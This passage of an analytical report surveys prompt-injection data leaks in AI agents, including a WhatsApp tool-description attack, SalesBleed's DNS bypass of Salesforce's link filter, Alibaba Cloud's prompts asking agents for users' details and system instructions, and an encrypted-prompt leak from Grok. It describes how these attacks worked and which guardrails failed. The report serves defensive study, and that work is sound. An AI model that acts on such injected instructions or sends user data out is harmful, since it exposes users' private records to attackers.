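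In the first, the user had also installed a tool that the attacker controlled. The attack worked without the agent calling this tool, because a model reads the description of every available tool. This description contained instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages, which led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker. The description was harmless when the user approved the tool, but it changed later and the assistant's software didn't tell the user.

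In the second experiment, the attacker only had to send the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder because the text from the first experiment failed until the researchers adapted it. They suspect that models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. They don't report how often either attack worked.

WhatsApp's encryption didn't stop the attack because it protects messages in transit, and the agent reads them afterwards with the user's own access. Sandboxing the attacker's tool wouldn't have stopped it either, because the model only had to read the tool's description for the attack to work.

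The only guardrail was a confirmation request before each tool call. The confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, but the stolen data was out of view. Even a user who wasn't tired of approving requests might have approved this one. Showing the whole message would have been better. A fixed rule that allowed messages only to people the user had named would have blocked both attacks without asking anyone, provided the attacker's text couldn't influence the rule.

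Invariant Labs names no fix and advises users to be careful about which tools they connect. It also advertises its own product, Invariant Guardrails. The researchers attacked a test setup and report no victims.

### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents that work on a company's customer records. Companies often let the public submit enquiries through a web form, and each enquiry becomes a record that an agent may later process. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, found that instructions submitted through such a form could make the agent look up other records and send them out. The attacker needed no account, and nobody at the company had to click anything.

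*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Zenity's researchers asked for company names and deal sizes in their demonstration. They warn that an attacker could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

A guardrail called Trusted URLs removes links to unapproved sites from the agent's output. The researchers got data past it by using DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. There was no second layer of protection, because the agent that read a stranger's enquiry also had permission to search other customers' records.

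Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, and Salesforce finished closing the gap in Trusted URLs on 18 August. Poireault mentions no victims and no reduction in what the agent can read, so that layer of protection may still be missing.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to its customers' agents

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had been sending instructions to customers' agents. This was not a research demonstration, and no one has shown that it was a crime.

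The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who was using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some queries returned a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text contained a request for the agent to provide the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of his code, and the agent's own instructions and tools, none of which were needed to answer his queries.

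Alibaba Cloud described the text as a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would use the data only for security. It promised to stop returning such prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but that explanation is incomplete because the developer later got the same text in reply to a single request.

The developer supplied nothing, and there is no sign that any other agent did. The company hasn't said whether it received any data. It is also not known what guardrails, if any, the developer's agent had, so the case can't be counted as a guardrail success.

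The text came from a legitimate supplier over a verified connection, so a developer using a system like FIDES might well have labelled the supplier's results as trusted. The policy would then have let the agent act on them. A rule limiting where the agent may send data would have avoided this weakness, unless the supplier's addresses were on the approved list, which seems quite likely.

### What the fixes changed

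| Case | Main layer that failed or was missing | Fix | What the fix acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Link redaction and browser policy | Reported limits on links, images and outside communication | Outward channel |
| WhatsApp | Confirmation window that hid the data | None named | Nothing |
| SalesBleed | Link filter, and too much access to records | Closed the gap in the filter | Outward channel |
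| Alibaba Cloud | Not known | The company said it would stop sending the prompts | The source of the text |

None of these fixes is known to have relied on better detection, although Microsoft and Salesforce may have improved their classifiers without announcing it. Reddy and Gujral cite reports that Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by removing certain links and images from incoming mail and adding options to limit outside communication. Willison called EchoLeak a variant of a data-theft attack already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined his three ingredients.

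Restricting one channel for outgoing data works no matter how the attacker words the message, but it leaves the other channels open. After Noma Security reported an earlier flaw, Salesforce changed Agentforce by September 2025. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, the change stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. SalesBleed got around what appears to be the same control within a year.

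Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to make Microsoft's assistants leak data. Zenity traces the use of automatically loaded images to a demonstration against Microsoft's Bing in June 2023, two years before EchoLeak became public. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which now employs the EchoLeak researchers.

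Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, had two leaks in the summer of 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that one began with a single malicious link and that Atlassian has fixed it. The other needed no click and bypassed the setting companies use to control Rovo's web searches, according to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

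A reference monitor has to check every access, and the controls in EchoLeak and SalesBleed did not. Listing every channel through which data can leave a large product is evidently difficult. Removing a permission is more robust than closing known channels, because it also covers the ones nobody has thought of. But it makes the agent less useful, which may be why vendors prefer to close channels.

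In a case from August 2026, a researcher at the security company Adversa used encrypted instructions to make xAI's assistant Grok leak users' chats and personal information. A filter that scanned the page as text could not have recognised the instructions, a problem Glukhov and colleagues had predicted three years earlier. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data at publication, although xAI had known since June.

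### Criminal use in 2026

There is much less evidence of criminals stealing data this way. The security company Proofpoint found people on underground forums advertising tools that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. In *Notes from Underground*, Proofpoint calls these methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the sample files. The adverts show that some sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has lost data to them.

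Proofpoint admits that the vast majority of reports of indirect injection still come from research and speculation. The admission is more credible because Proofpoint sells protection against these attacks and would benefit if customers thought the threat was growing. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

The one concrete case that Proofpoint cites comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, in which Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported injections on live websites. A scam page contained hidden text meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve its advertisements. This was a real attack on an LLM application, but it aimed to bypass ad review, not to steal data.

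Google looked for attacks more systematically. In April 2026 it published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month:

1. Software searched the pages for phrases typical of injections.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what the suspicious text was for and whether it belonged on the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

Google's first step mostly found articles about prompt injection. Much of the rest was pranks, attempts to promote a business and requests that AI systems stay away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were simple. None of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025 appeared in significant numbers.

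The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number. The search looked for known phrases, so it would have missed an injection worded like EchoLeak's. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email. Google sells both AI assistants and security services, so it has reasons both to understate the threat and to exaggerate it.

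A guardrail on a victim's chatbot does not stop criminals who attack with their own AI agents. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift towards using AI on an industrial scale in such operations. Protection against these attacks depends on the victim's ordinary security and, if the attacker uses a commercial model, on its developer's defences against misuse.

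### Why cases can't be counted

Each of these reports proves that an attack route existed, and the more detailed ones identify a control that would have closed it. The reports are much less informative in aggregate.

One problem is deciding what to count as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-written entry *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws that the company Capsule Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce and a Microsoft product. The entry classes the flaws as direct harm because of "unauthorized data exfiltration", but also says that researchers found them and both companies patched them. If such entries were counted as attacks, the total would depend partly on how hard researchers looked for flaws.

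The absence of known victims is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In EchoLeak, the answer didn't mention the email, and the user would have noticed at most a broken image, so a victim would have had nothing to report. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints because the attack passed through its own servers, where it could look for traces. Invariant Labs' attack, however, would have left its traces in an ordinary messaging account.

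These reports also leave out every attack that a guardrail stopped. The account of EchoLeak would be the same whether Microsoft's classifier had blocked ten thousand hostile emails before January 2025 or none. Only production records could show how many it blocked.
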